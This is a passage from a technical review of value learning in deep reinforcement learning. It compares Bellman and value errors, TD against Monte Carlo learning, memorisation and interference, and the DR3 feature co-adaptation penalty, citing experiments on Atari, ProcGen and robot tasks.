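As the noise increased, the full-gradient critic's Bellman error fell to a sixteenth of its starting level, while its value error rose about tenfold. The semi-gradient critic had far larger Bellman errors but much smaller value errors, and its values were more accurate on every noisy dataset in all five tasks. On one task, though, some semi-gradient runs diverged at the two lowest noise levels, and the published averages exclude those runs.

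The full-gradient method can reduce its loss by changing predictions for actions that are not in the data. Fitted Q-evaluation keeps its targets fixed, which helps if they are accurate enough. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that an exact round of it reduces the largest value error on the dataset if every discounted target error is smaller than that. In the engine example, if the missing pair stayed at +10, fitted Q-evaluation would raise the values of the three observed pairs by as much as 9, even if the critic started with the correct values for them. The method therefore depends on the network generalising well during training.

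When the data cover very few state-action pairs, even the semi-gradient may not help. The economics survey trained both kinds of critic, using Q-learning's maximum in their targets, on a model of investment with 4,795 possible state-action pairs. The 2,000 training transitions covered only 11 of them. The average Bellman error on the data was about 0.0001 for the full gradient and 0.21 for the semi-gradient, but their average value errors over all pairs were 7.38 and 7.31, a difference that chance could easily explain. For either critic, the action with the highest estimated value was the right one in only 6% to 7% of states.

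Even with full data coverage, a critic with a small but nonzero Bellman error can have much larger value errors, because value errors of the same sign can partly cancel in the Bellman error. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 1 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 0.01. A critic that is randomly 1 too high or 1 too low has value errors of the same size, but its average absolute Bellman error is about 1. At this $\gamma$, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

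Fujimoto and colleagues tested this by training critics on one complete expert episode, so no relevant transition was missing. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the full-gradient critic had an average Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.4. A critic trained on Monte Carlo returns had a Bellman error of 2.76, nearly seven times as large, but a value error of only 2.75.

### Approximation, sampling and moving targets

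In an earlier paper, *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the possible causes of bad values. They used eight problems small enough to solve exactly, including grid worlds and a simplified pendulum. They started with a version of Q-learning that updated every state-action pair towards an exactly computed target, then added the usual sources of error.

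Even with exact targets and complete data, small networks learned solutions much worse than the best they could represent. Fu and colleagues suggest that a bootstrapped network must be able to represent every intermediate value function during training, as well as the final one. Large networks did better. Only 0.9% of all runs with networks diverged.

Limited data caused overfitting. Networks trained on fewer samples had higher Bellman errors when tested on the full distribution, and their policies achieved lower returns. Taking too many gradient steps per sample also lowered returns. Stopping each round of fitting at the best point raised returns modestly, but the experimenters could find that point only because they could compute the right answers. Large networks still achieved higher returns than small ones, because the small networks' approximation errors reduced returns more than the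 large networks' extra overfitting did.

Non-stationarity mattered less than many researchers had assumed. Training was usually fastest and gave the best final results when the targets moved all the way to their new values in each round. Slower targets helped only the two smallest networks, and only slightly. The size of the shift in the data distribution between rounds had little correlation with returns. Coverage mattered more, since training that spread its weight broadly over states and actions generally gave better policies than training that concentrated on those the current policy visited.

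The experiments varied network size, sample size and target speed directly, but the result on shifting data is a correlation. All the test problems were tiny by the standards of deep reinforcement learning, and a factor that does little harm alone could still do harm when combined with others.

### What each measurement can miss

Different measurements would give very different impressions of the two faulty engine critics, which have errors of +10 and −5 at the missing pair.

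| Measurement | Critic with error +10 | Critic with error −5 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman error on new data with the same gap | 0 | 0 | The missing pair is still missing |
| Monte Carlo rollouts of the policy from low mileage | Predicted 13.53, actual 5.34 | Predicted 1.25, actual 5.34 | Needs a simulator or live trials |
| Return from low mileage when following the critic | 5.34, the best possible | 3.45, below the best possible | Doesn't identify the cause, and the best possible return is usually unknown |

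Of these measurements, only Monte Carlo rollouts show that both critics are wrong. However, they test only the states where they start, and they may be unavailable in offline learning, because the recorded returns come from the policy that collected the data rather than the one being evaluated.

Held-out TD error can reveal TD-overfitting, in which it rises while training TD error falls. In their 2025 scaling study, Fu and colleagues attribute this pattern to the targets. But squaring the TD error adds a further bias. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the expected squared TD error equals the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target.

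In the engine example, choosing the critic with the lower held-out TD error can mean choosing the wrong one. Suppose a critic predicts 10 both for keeping a low-mileage engine and for replacing a high-mileage one, as if wear didn't matter. The target for keeping a low-mileage engine is then $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$ whether or not the engine wears. If the critic predicts 9.2 and 8.5 for the other two state-action pairs, its TD error is exactly zero on every recorded transition, although its values are between 4.2 and 5.7 too high. The correct critic's target does depend on whether the engine wears, so its mean squared TD error is 0.22 when a low-mileage engine is kept.

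Zitovsky and colleagues remove this bias by training a second model to predict the average target and comparing the critic with that model on held-out data. They also prove that a low enough Bellman error guarantees accurate values and a good policy if the data cover every pair. If the four engine pairs are equally common in the data, the root-mean-square value error is at most 20 times the root-mean-square Bellman error. The bound becomes useless as the rarest pair's share of the data approaches zero, so it doesn't contradict the result of Fujimoto and colleagues.

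On four Atari games, Zitovsky and colleagues tested how well several measures could pick the best five of 100 critics without playing the game. They scored the picks from 0% for the worst possible five to 100% for the best. Their corrected measure scored between 65% and 95%, depending on the game, and the ordinary held-out TD error scored between 47% and 87%. Computing the correction took almost a week per dataset on six high-end graphics processors, and it worked poorly when all the critics had high Bellman errors.

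Held-out TD error can also help identify the best agent when agents learn online. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained agents at four update-to-data ratios, ranked them by return from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and checked which measure was best at selecting the top agent. On a fish-swimming task, the agents chosen by held-out TD error had an average rank of 1.36, against 2.44 for training TD error and 2.22 for the gap between predictions and Monte Carlo returns. Across seven tasks the advantage was much smaller, at 1.61 against 1.70 for both alternatives.

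These agents all learned from the same recorded data. Without shared data, comparing their TD errors could mislead, because an agent that finds larger rewards tends to have larger TD errors, and the agent with the lowest error may have learned least. Li and colleagues used held-out TD error to choose between regularisation methods during online training, with all the agents sharing one replay buffer. Selecting this way usually matched the best method, but it led to an inferior method on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum.

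## Does learning from its own predictions make a network memorise?

When the data omit an action, a critic's estimate of that action's value depends on how the network generalises from the actions in the data. Several researchers have argued that bootstrapping weakens generalisation and makes a network more likely to memorise each state's value separately, as a table does. In some experiments bootstrapped critics do share less between states. But the evidence that this makes them generalise worse is mostly indirect, and in a direct comparison from 2025, TD learning, which bootstraps, generalised slightly better than Monte Carlo learning, which does not.

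### How an update on one state affects another

When states share weights, a small SGD step on a state $u$ changes the prediction for another state $v$ by

$$\Delta V_w(v) \approx \eta\,\delta_u\,\bar\rho_{uv}, \qquad \bar\rho_{uv} = \nabla_w V_w(u)^\top \nabla_w V_w(v)$$

where $\delta_u$ is the TD error at $u$. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call $\bar\rho_{uv}$ the function interference between the two states. Multiplying it by both TD errors gives the loss interference, $\rho_{uv} = \delta_u \delta_v \bar\rho_{uv}$. If this is positive, a step on $u$ also reduces the loss on $v$, as long as the target at $v$ stays put.

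A table has no interference between states, so it can't generalise to new ones. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network needs some interference to generalise, although interference doesn't ensure that it extrapolates correctly. Too much can also do harm, as in the earlier example where the values diverged. There, $V(1) = w$ and $V(2) = 2w$, so the function interference is 2. A critic that behaves more like a table may be more stable but worse on new states.

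### Classifying images through a small window

Bengio and colleagues turned two image collections, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, into exploration tasks so that they could compare reinforcement learning with classification on the same images and network architectures. The agent at first sees only an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of an image. It can move the window in four directions to reveal more, or choose one of the ten labels. The episode ends when the agent picks the right label or after 20 steps. The agents learned by a variant of Q-learning, from between 20 and 50,000 training images.

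Bengio and colleagues found that classifiers with lower function interference tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, but Q-learning networks with lower interference tended to have larger gaps when given enough images. When they pooled all network and dataset sizes, the correlation between interference and gap was above 0.9 for classification and weakly negative for Q-learning. They concluded that low-interference solutions generalise in classification but often memorise in TD learning.

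The pooled figures are hard to interpret because the number of training images almost entirely determined the gap. They may mainly reflect how interference changes with the amount of data. Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on two regression problems, using robot-arm data and California house prices. These problems have fixed targets and no bootstrapping, yet their pooled correlations were also weakly negative. At a fixed dataset size, regression looked more like classification, but not consistently. For house prices, the correlation was positive only when the networks had most or all of the data. Part of the contrast may therefore come from predicting numbers instead of classes, and Bengio and colleagues note the resemblance between regression and TD learning.

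### Neighbouring states in Atari games

Their Atari experiments are better controlled, because several of the networks learned from the same recordings of expert play in Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest. After each update on one state, Bengio and colleagues measured how the TD loss changed on states up to 30 steps before and after that state. When networks regressed on Monte Carlo returns or on the expert network's values, an update usually reduced the loss on states within about ten steps. Under Q-learning, the reduction was less than a tenth as large and faded faster with distance. The loss on neighbouring states rose slightly with plain SGD and with the RMSProp optimiser.

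One of the regressions used one-step targets like those in Q-learning, but took the next state's value from the finished expert network. It helped neighbouring states about as much as regression on the expert's values did, so one-step targets do no harm here when they are accurate and fixed. The difference appears when the targets come from the network's own unfinished predictions. It is still unclear how much of this difference is due to the network's features, because the reduction in loss is proportional to both TD errors and could be small because those errors are small.

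Bengio and colleagues also varied the amount of bootstrapping with TD($\lambda$), which averages targets that look different numbers of steps ahead. $\lambda = 0$ gives one-step TD learning, and $\lambda = 1$ gives Monte Carlo learning. They compared loss gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the errors, and found that on Ms. Pac-Man, gradients at neighbouring states became more similar as $\lambda$ rose. This is their clearest evidence that bootstrapping itself matters, because only $\lambda$ changed.

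They attribute the effect to the signs of the TD errors. Take six successive states with no rewards and $\gamma = 1$. If the predictions are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, each of the first five is 1 below its target, and an update that raises one value should raise its neighbours too. If they are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign, so an update that raises all the values together makes about half of them worse. Monte Carlo targets for neighbouring states share most of their rewards, so their errors are less likely to alternate. In the Ms. Pac-Man runs, networks with higher function interference also had more sign changes between neighbouring states (a correlation of 0.71), and networks with high levels of both earned the lowest rewards. But the $\lambda$ experiment measured gradients in a familiar game and didn't test whether the networks with less similar gradients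 did worse on unseen states.

### Why TD learning fits differences first

Lyle and colleagues proposed a mathematical reason why bootstrapping might lead to memorisation. Their analysis starts with a table of values, a fixed policy and equally frequent updates to all states. Let $P$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and $e_t = V_t - V_\pi$ the value error at time $t$. With very small steps, the errors follow

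$$\text{TD:}\quad \frac{de_t}{dt} = -(I - \gamma P)\,e_t \qquad\qquad \text{Monte Carlo:}\quad \frac{de_t}{dt} = -e_t$$

An eigenvector of $P$ is a pattern of values across states that $P$ only rescales, by a factor $\lambda$ called its eigenvalue (unrelated to the $\lambda$ in TD($\lambda$)). If such patterns are enough to describe any error, each one shrinks separately. Under TD learning, its size is proportional to

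$$e^{-t(1-\gamma\lambda)}$$

Under Monte Carlo learning, every pattern shrinks as $e^{-t}$. The eigenvalue $\lambda$ also measures how smooth a pattern is over time. A pattern with $\lambda = 1$, such as a constant, stays the same in expectation from one step to the next, while one with a negative $\lambda$ tends to change sign at each step.

Suppose an agent moves between two states, switching with probability 0.75 at each step. One eigenvector is $(1,1)$, with $\lambda = 1$, and the other is $(1,-1)$, with $\lambda = -0.5$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, TD learning corrects the common level at a rate of 0.01 and the difference between the states at a rate of 1.495, about 150 times as fast. With rewards of 1.595 in the first state and −1.395 in the second, the true values are 11 and 9. Starting from zero, the predictions develop as follows:

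| Time | TD predictions | Monte Carlo predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 and −0.68 | 6.95 and 5.69 |
| 5 | 1.49 and −0.51 | 10.93 and 8.94 |
| 100 | 7.32 and 5.32 | 11.00 and 9.00 |
| 500 | 10.93 and 8.93 | 11.00 and 9.00 |

At time 5, TD learning has the difference of 2 between the values almost exactly right, but both values are still about 9.5 too low. The TD loss gives little weight to an error shared by both values, as with the earlier critic that was 1 too high everywhere. TD learning is faster than Monte Carlo only on patterns with negative eigenvalues, so its bias comes largely from learning smooth patterns slowly.

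### From early targets to lasting features

A table has no features, so explaining memorisation in a network requires a further step. Lyle and colleagues suggest that the network's early targets contain many local jumps and little of the value function's broad structure. They propose that the network fits these targets by learning features that separate neighbouring states, and that it keeps these features after the targets improve. To test whether such features persist, they trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then fine-tuned them on a value function. These networks interpolated badly between the training states. The experiment shows that rapidly varying targets can impair interpolation even after the network trains on better ones, although the early targets were artificial rather than produced by TD learning.

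Lyle and colleagues' calculation for networks is less conclusive. Finite step sizes add a penalty on large loss gradients, which favours low interference when the targets are jagged. Finite step sizes also add a term that aligns the gradients of consecutive states. The researchers acknowledge that this alignment seems at odds with table-like updates. It looks closer to feature co-adaptation, in which the features of consecutive state-action pairs grow more similar. Lyle and colleagues argue informally that jagged targets still push the network towards separate features.

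### Counting independent updates

To measure memorisation in trained agents, Lyle and colleagues sampled a set of transitions and took one optimisation step on each, always starting from the same weights. They recorded how each step changed the predictions for all the sampled states, which gives a square matrix. The update rank is the number of its singular values that exceed a tenth of the largest, or roughly the number of independent ways the updates change the predictions. It would be 100 for a table updated on 100 different states, and 1 for a network with a single weight that scaled all its predictions.

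Deep Q-networks trained on Atari games with frequent rewards started with a low update rank, but after 5 million frames it had risen well above that of a randomly initialised network. Networks trained without reward kept a low update rank throughout. This fits the theory, since their true values are zero everywhere and so have no jumps. These networks also bootstrapped, so bootstrapping alone does not raise the update rank. However, a network with nothing to learn may keep a low rank for simpler reasons.

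Lyle and colleagues also trained new networks to copy a finished Q-network's values, which is regression with fixed targets. The new networks' update rank started well below the finished network's, but it also rose during training. Networks that copied only the advantages (each action's value minus the average over actions) had a much lower update rank than the others and still performed well. Update rank is therefore affected by what a network has to predict as well as by how it gets its targets.

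The same question arises in the comparison with policy gradients. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on ten levels of each game in ProcGen, a suite of 16 games whose levels are generated by a program. The actor and critic shared a network in PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, but had separate networks in a related method called DAAC. DAAC's critic had a higher update rank than the other networks at least early in training, and often throughout. However, they calculated the policies' update rank from changes in action probabilities instead of changes in value, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

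Actors and critics also need different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) examined PPO agents on ProcGen. Compared with a shared network, a separate critic held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and a separate actor held 20% less. They attribute this to the networks' different tasks, and give the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to know whether the current part is defective. To predict the return, the critic also has to know how many parts are left, which differs between levels. A critic trained on Monte Carlo returns would need this information too, so this explanation for level-specific critics doesn't depend on bootstrapping.

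### Training a fresh network on a finished one

If early targets leave lasting damage, a new network never trained on them should generalise better. Lyle and colleagues tested this by distillation, in which a freshly initialised student network learns to copy the outputs of a trained teacher. On Atari games, students were more likely than their teachers to keep choosing the same action when the experimenters added noise to the screen. Students that copied the teacher's actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the teacher's return in three of four games.

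Lyle and colleagues distilled the policies of PPO agents on ProcGen and tested the students on new levels. The students' generalisation gaps were generally as small as their teachers' or smaller, and their test returns were clearly higher in five games, including BigFish and Climber. Lyle and colleagues attribute these results to both the absence of TD gradients and the fixed targets. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because every student had both advantages. It also distilled policies, not critics, so it only indirectly tests whether bootstrapping harms a critic.

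Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the TD theory explains the benefits of distillation only indirectly. They studied two other factors, the variety of the data and averaging over several students. In one task, a robot arm reaches for a target from a shoulder position that can lie anywhere on a circle. All the students scored about 1.17 on the training positions. On new positions, single students trained on two, four and eight positions scored 0.39, 0.78 and 1.11. Averaging 100 students trained on four positions raised the score on new positions from 0.78 to 0.98. Some of these students had large generalisation gaps even though none of them bootstrapped.

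In Four Rooms, a grid world with changing layouts, the PPO teacher scored 0.74 on new layouts. In one comparison, a single student scored 0.72 and an ensemble of ten scored 0.84. Training a new network without TD gradients was therefore not enough to improve on the teacher there. Weltevrede and colleagues obtained a significant improvement by combining an ensemble with data from more varied starting states. *Representation Convergence* (2025) interprets another form of distillation on ProcGen as regularisation. In this method, two PPO agents train together with their ordinary reinforcement learning loss plus a penalty for disagreeing with each other.

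### From tables to deep networks

The eigenvector result describes a table, but a neural network has a bias of its own. It usually learns functions that vary slowly with the input before those that vary quickly. The two-state example shows how these biases compete. Suppose the gradients at both states have length 1 and their inner product is $k$, which stays constant during training. The learning rates then become:

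| Similarity of gradients, $k$ | TD: level | TD: difference | Monte Carlo: level | Monte Carlo: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a table) | 0.010 | 1.495 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.019 | 0.150 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.015 | 1.99 | 0.01 |

Above $k \approx 0.987$, even TD learning corrects the level before the difference. So a deep network need not fit the jumps first if its gradients at neighbouring states are similar enough. The rates are this simple only because the example is symmetric. Lyle and colleagues note that there is generally no such formula, and that states close together in time can look very different, as when a player walks through a door into a new level of a game.

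Calculations like this also leave out much of real training. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025), which uses the same kind of theory, assumes an infinitely wide network, fixed data, a fixed policy, a condition on the gradients that makes TD learning converge, and no target network. At infinite width the gradients stay constant during training, so the theory can't describe how a network comes to memorise.

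Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022), in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, found a case where the network's own bias dominated. They trained a four-layer network on a problem with a one-dimensional state and a jagged value function, using fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that uses a fixed dataset. The network smoothed over the jumps. It also did so when trained directly on the correct values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. Tripling the network's depth did not help, but training for five times as long gave a good fit.

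Yang and colleagues then changed the network's first layer so that updates had more local effects. On simulated robot tasks, this sped up learning. Removing the target network then caused only minor losses in seven of eight tasks, whereas standard networks failed without one in all eight. Less interference helped in these tasks, but the test used the training environments, so it would not show a loss of generalisation to new ones.

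Other researchers also see too much sharing as the problem. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) treats an update's side effects on other states as harmful and tries to reduce them. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how such effects can inflate values. In a network with a separate output for each action, a reward that raises an action's value in one state also raises its value in the next state. The maximum in Q-learning is then likely to select the same action, and in the experiments it was strongly biased towards doing so. The inflated value enters the target and raises the first value again. In their 2025 scaling study, Fu and colleagues likewise attribute TD-overfitting to limited capacity and moving targets, not to memorised values.

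A network can also learn useful features from bootstrapped targets that are not yet accurate. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, 2026) proved this for two-layer networks on a constructed family of problems, where values depend on unknown quadratic functions of a $d$-dimensional observation. Once the targets carry some information, a single TD update aligns the hidden features with the quadratic part of the target. Updating all the weights produces a response $2(d+1)$ times as large as updating only the output layer. Under further conditions, the critic for an earlier step with no reward of its own can learn from a partly trained critic for a later step.

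The proof shows that bootstrapping doesn't always lead to memorisation, but its setting removes two likely causes of memorisation. Each step of the episode has its own network, so an update never shifts its own target through shared weights. The agent also collects new data for every update, so it has little opportunity to memorise old examples.

### Direct comparisons of TD and Monte Carlo learning

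Two recent studies changed the targets and measured performance. One of them, *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), trained a critic alongside a language model and tested the language model on competition mathematics. Training was more stable when the critic learned from the final reward than when it learned from slightly bootstrapped targets (TD($\lambda$) with $\lambda = 0.99$). The bootstrapped critic soon explained nearly all the variation in its targets, but that did not make it accurate about the rewards, because the targets included its own earlier predictions. This problem comes from biased targets and can occur without memorisation.

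*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) tested generalisation directly. In one task, agents learned to move boxes from one quarter of a grid to an adjacent quarter, and were then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, a deep Q-network trained by TD learning was almost perfect on the test, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, the Q-network's success rate on the test also fell to zero.

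In another task, agents trained with one of three boxes already in place and then had to move all three. Most TD and Monte Carlo methods generalised well. The exception was a Monte Carlo version of the deep Q-network, which Bortkiewicz and colleagues think explored poorly. Larger critics narrowed the generalisation gap for both methods, and network size mattered more than the choice between TD and Monte Carlo.

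If bootstrapping always led to table-like memorisation, the TD agents should have done worse than the Monte Carlo agents. But the tests favour TD learning in one respect, since they reward combining parts of different episodes, which bootstrapping does by design. Each agent also collected its own data, so differences in exploration may have affected the results. The comparison used a small grid without images, so it does not test whether TD learning weakens generalisation to unfamiliar screens, which Lyle and colleagues tested on ProcGen.

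## Does the noise in gradient descent favour bad value functions?

In supervised learning, many networks can fit the same data, and noise in the updates can help training find one that generalises well. Kumar and colleagues argue in *DR3* that in TD learning the same noise favours bad critics, which tie a state-action pair too closely to the pair that follows it. This is almost the opposite of the complaint that bootstrapped critics generalise too little between states. A penalty derived from the theory clearly improved offline agents. The evidence that noise causes the problem is weaker, because the main experiments varied the targets and features but not the noise.

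### Features that collapse onto a few directions

The theory grew out of an earlier observation about the last hidden layer of a value network. This layer turns each state-action pair $x = (s,a)$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$, and the predicted value is a weighted sum of them. Stacking the features of many pairs gives a matrix whose singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ measure how strongly the features vary along each of $d$ directions. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that make up 99% of the total:

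$$\text{effective rank} = \min\Big\{k : \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_k}{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_d} \ge 0.99\Big\}$$

Four features with singular values of 90, 9.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an effective rank of 2. If all four values were equal, the effective rank would be 4.

In *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tracked this rank in deep Q-networks. It fell steeply after an early period of learning, and returns generally fell with it. On Atari games with a fixed dataset, only 20 to 100 of 512 directions stayed active, and using four times as much data did not prevent the fall. In online training, the rank fell earlier when the network took more gradient steps per unit of new data. They called the effect implicit under-parameterisation because a large network comes to behave like a small one.

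They then removed possible causes one at a time. The rank still fell when they restarted the network from fresh weights for each new set of targets, and when the network only had to evaluate a fixed policy. It did not fall when the network was trained to predict Monte Carlo returns instead. In a grid world small enough to solve exactly, the collapsing features also became steadily worse at representing the correct values, even with the best possible output weights.

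Their explanation relies on repeated bootstrapping, not noise. In their first model, each round of fitting weakens some patterns in the targets more than others, and the next round bootstraps from the result. If one round multiplies a pattern by $s$, its total strength builds up as $1 + s + s^2 + \dots$. A pattern that starts at strength 1 grows to 10 if $s = 0.9$, but to 1.43 if $s = 0.3$. A second model, a deep linear network, applies the argument to features. There, gradient descent enlarges the large singular values much faster than the small ones, and repeated bootstrapping compounds the difference.

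To test whether the collapse does harm, Kumar and colleagues penalised the gap between the largest and smallest squared singular values. With 5% of the Atari replay data, the penalty improved a deep Q-network on all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%. It improved CQL, an offline method that lowers doubtful value estimates, on 11 of 16 games, by a median of 14.1%. In online training, it raised median performance by 20.6% for Rainbow, an extended deep Q-network, but lowered it by 11.5% for the standard one. They concluded that the penalty addresses a symptom rather than the root cause.

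### How noise could choose between perfect fits

*DR3* looked for that root cause in the label-noise theory from supervised learning. Write $x_i$ for a recorded pair and $x_i'$ for the next state together with the action that the policy takes there. Kumar and colleagues add random noise $\varepsilon$ with covariance $M$ to each TD update:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \sum_i \nabla Q(x_i)\,[\,Q(x_i) - r_i - \gamma Q(x_i')\,] + \eta\,\varepsilon$$

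Suppose training has reached weights $w^*$ with zero TD error on every transition. Without noise, the weights would stay there. Noise displaces them by a small amount $\nu$, and to a first approximation the next update changes this displacement by $-\eta G\nu$, where

$$G = \sum_i \nabla Q(x_i)\,[\,\nabla Q(x_i) - \gamma \nabla Q(x_i')\,]^\top$$

The solution is stable under two conditions. First, no eigenvalue of $G$ can have a negative real part, and any complex eigenvalues must have a positive real part. Otherwise, small displacements from the solution grow, and TD learning leaves it even without noise.

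The second condition concerns directions in which $G$ has no effect. There are many such directions because the network has far more weights than the dataset has transitions. Nothing pulls the weights back along these directions, so smaller, second-order effects determine how the weights move. These effects depend on squares of the displacement, which don't average out to zero, so they add up to a slow drift. At a stable solution, this drift must be zero.

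In the simplest noise model, where the accumulated displacements are equally large in every direction, the drift follows the slope of

$$R_{\mathrm{TD}}(w) = \sum_i \Big( \lVert \nabla Q(x_i) \rVert^2 - \gamma\, \nabla Q(x_i)^\top \mathrm{sg}[\nabla Q(x_i')] \Big)$$

where sg is a stop-gradient, explained below. The first term is the supervised label-noise regulariser, which favours small gradients. The second term appears only in TD learning. Its sign is negative, so the drift can lower $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ by increasing the dot product between the gradients on the two sides of a backup, the step that bases one pair's target on the next pair's prediction. For the output weights, these gradients are simply the features, so the theory predicts feature co-adaptation. It predicts no such effect in a linear critic, whose gradients do not depend on its weights.

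The table shows $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ for four possible gradients $b$ at the next pair, when $\gamma = 0.9$ and the recorded pair has gradient $a = (1,0)$. In the third column, the next pair is missing from the data. In the fourth, it is also recorded and leads back to the first pair.

| Next gradient $b$ | Dot product | $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$, next pair missing | $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$, next pair recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
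| (0, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | −1.7 | 4.6 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | −8.0 | 83.0 |

A longer $b$ keeps lowering the total when the next pair is missing from the data, but if that pair is recorded, the total also includes the squared length of $b$, which soon outweighs the reduction. If the next pairs are the recorded pairs in a different order, the sum of their dot products can't exceed the sum of the squared lengths. $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is then at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of squared lengths, so it can't be negative.

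The stop-gradient treats $\nabla Q(x_i')$ as a constant in the drift calculation because the TD update does not differentiate its target. The drift therefore pulls $a$ towards $b$, while $b$ moves only as a side effect of the shared weights. So training does not descend $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ as it would an ordinary function, and the lower bound on $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is only a guide to what training will do. The proof also gives the second term twice its weight in the published formula, and with the doubled weight the bound fails for $\gamma$ above ½. The conclusion about recorded pairs still holds in the example. If the network could change both gradients freely, the drift would pull $a$ towards $0.9b$ and $b$ towards $0.9a$, and both would shrink to zero.

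The negative entries in the table violate the first stability condition, because $R_{\mathrm{TD}}$ is the sum of the eigenvalues of $G$, and a negative sum means that at least one eigenvalue has a negative real part. Noise can therefore push a critic towards the edge of stability, but the critic can't settle beyond it. Kumar and colleagues prove that linear TD learning similarly fails to converge if the sum of the feature dot products across backups is at least $1/\gamma$ times the sum of the squared feature lengths. The earlier critic with $V(1) = w$ and $V(2) = 2w$, trained on state 1 alone, is an example, with a dot product of 2 and a squared length of 1.

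### The same Atari data, trained four ways

To see whether co-adaptation occurs in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained networks on 1% of the replay data from two Atari games. The first three methods in the table below estimate the value of the policy that collected the data.

| Training method | Next action used in the target | Feature dot products across a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on Monte Carlo returns | None | Low and flat |
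| Offline SARSA | The action recorded in the data | Low and fairly flat |
| TD learning | Average over the data-collecting policy's actions | Kept rising |
| Q-learning | Action with the highest prediction | Kept rising |

Offline SARSA also bootstraps, so bootstrapping alone does not produce co-adaptation. Unlike offline SARSA, TD learning uses out-of-sample actions, which the data-collecting policy might have chosen in a given state but did not. TD learning's dot products rose even while the average predicted value was stable, although TD learning eventually became unstable. In two grid worlds with only 256 recorded transitions, the dot products of both methods rose together at first, and then only TD learning's kept growing.

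This is good evidence that out-of-sample actions matter. It is less informative about noise, because missing actions can lead to wrong values even without noise, as in the bus-engine example.

In another experiment, deep Q-networks and CQL started from a trained critic that played well and had small feature dot products. Further training on the fixed dataset immediately made the policies worse and raised the dot products, while the training loss generally stayed small. On Asterix, CQL's score fell from 5,000 to about 2,000 over 100 evaluation rounds. The theory predicts this, since a good solution can be unstable. But the decline could also come from value errors that barely affect the loss.

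### Penalising the dot products

The practical remedy, also called DR3, adds the sum of $\phi(x_i)^\top \phi(x_i')$ to the loss, multiplied by a tunable constant. The gradient flows through both factors, which worked slightly better than keeping the stop-gradient. Kumar and colleagues tested DR3 on 17 Atari games with CQL and with REM, which trains on random mixtures of several value estimates. The scores below are averaged over all of training, so an agent that gets worse later in training scores lower. Each is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results.

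| Data | CQL | CQL with DR3 | REM | REM with DR3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 1% of the replay data | 43.7 | 56.9 | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Random 5% of the replay data | 78.1 | 105.7 | 25.9 | 60.2 |
| First 10%, from early and weaker play | 59.3 | 65.8 | 53.3 | 73.8 |

The penalty also helped on simulated robot tasks. In one, a four-legged robot has to cross a medium-sized maze. After two million gradient steps, CQL scored 24 without the penalty and 73 with it, averaged over three runs.

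DR3 reduced the decline in performance but didn't stop it. The Atari agents still fell below their peaks, and in the Asterix test CQL with DR3 dropped from 5,000 to about 4,300. These experiments directly change the feature dot products, so they support the claim that large dot products do harm, but they don't show why the dot products grew. The penalty's effect also doesn't depend much on the noise model. A version using the label-noise covariance took about eight days to train and performed much like the simple version on four of five games.

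Measuring the angle between the features is also not enough. In the Atari runs without DR3, consecutive features already pointed in nearly the same direction, but their cosine similarities near 1 did not indicate failure. On Hopper, a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, the cosine similarity fell during training while the dot products grew, so the features must have become longer.

### Does a low rank cause poor performance?

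DR3 usually prevented rank collapse in CQL and deep Q-networks, although it contains no term for rank. When added to REM, it lowered the effective rank but still improved the scores. Without DR3, REM's features had high rank but were co-adapted.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) tested the link between rank and performance much more widely in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*. In a narrow set of offline Atari experiments, networks with higher rank earned higher returns. When the researchers added more kinds of models and a wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed.

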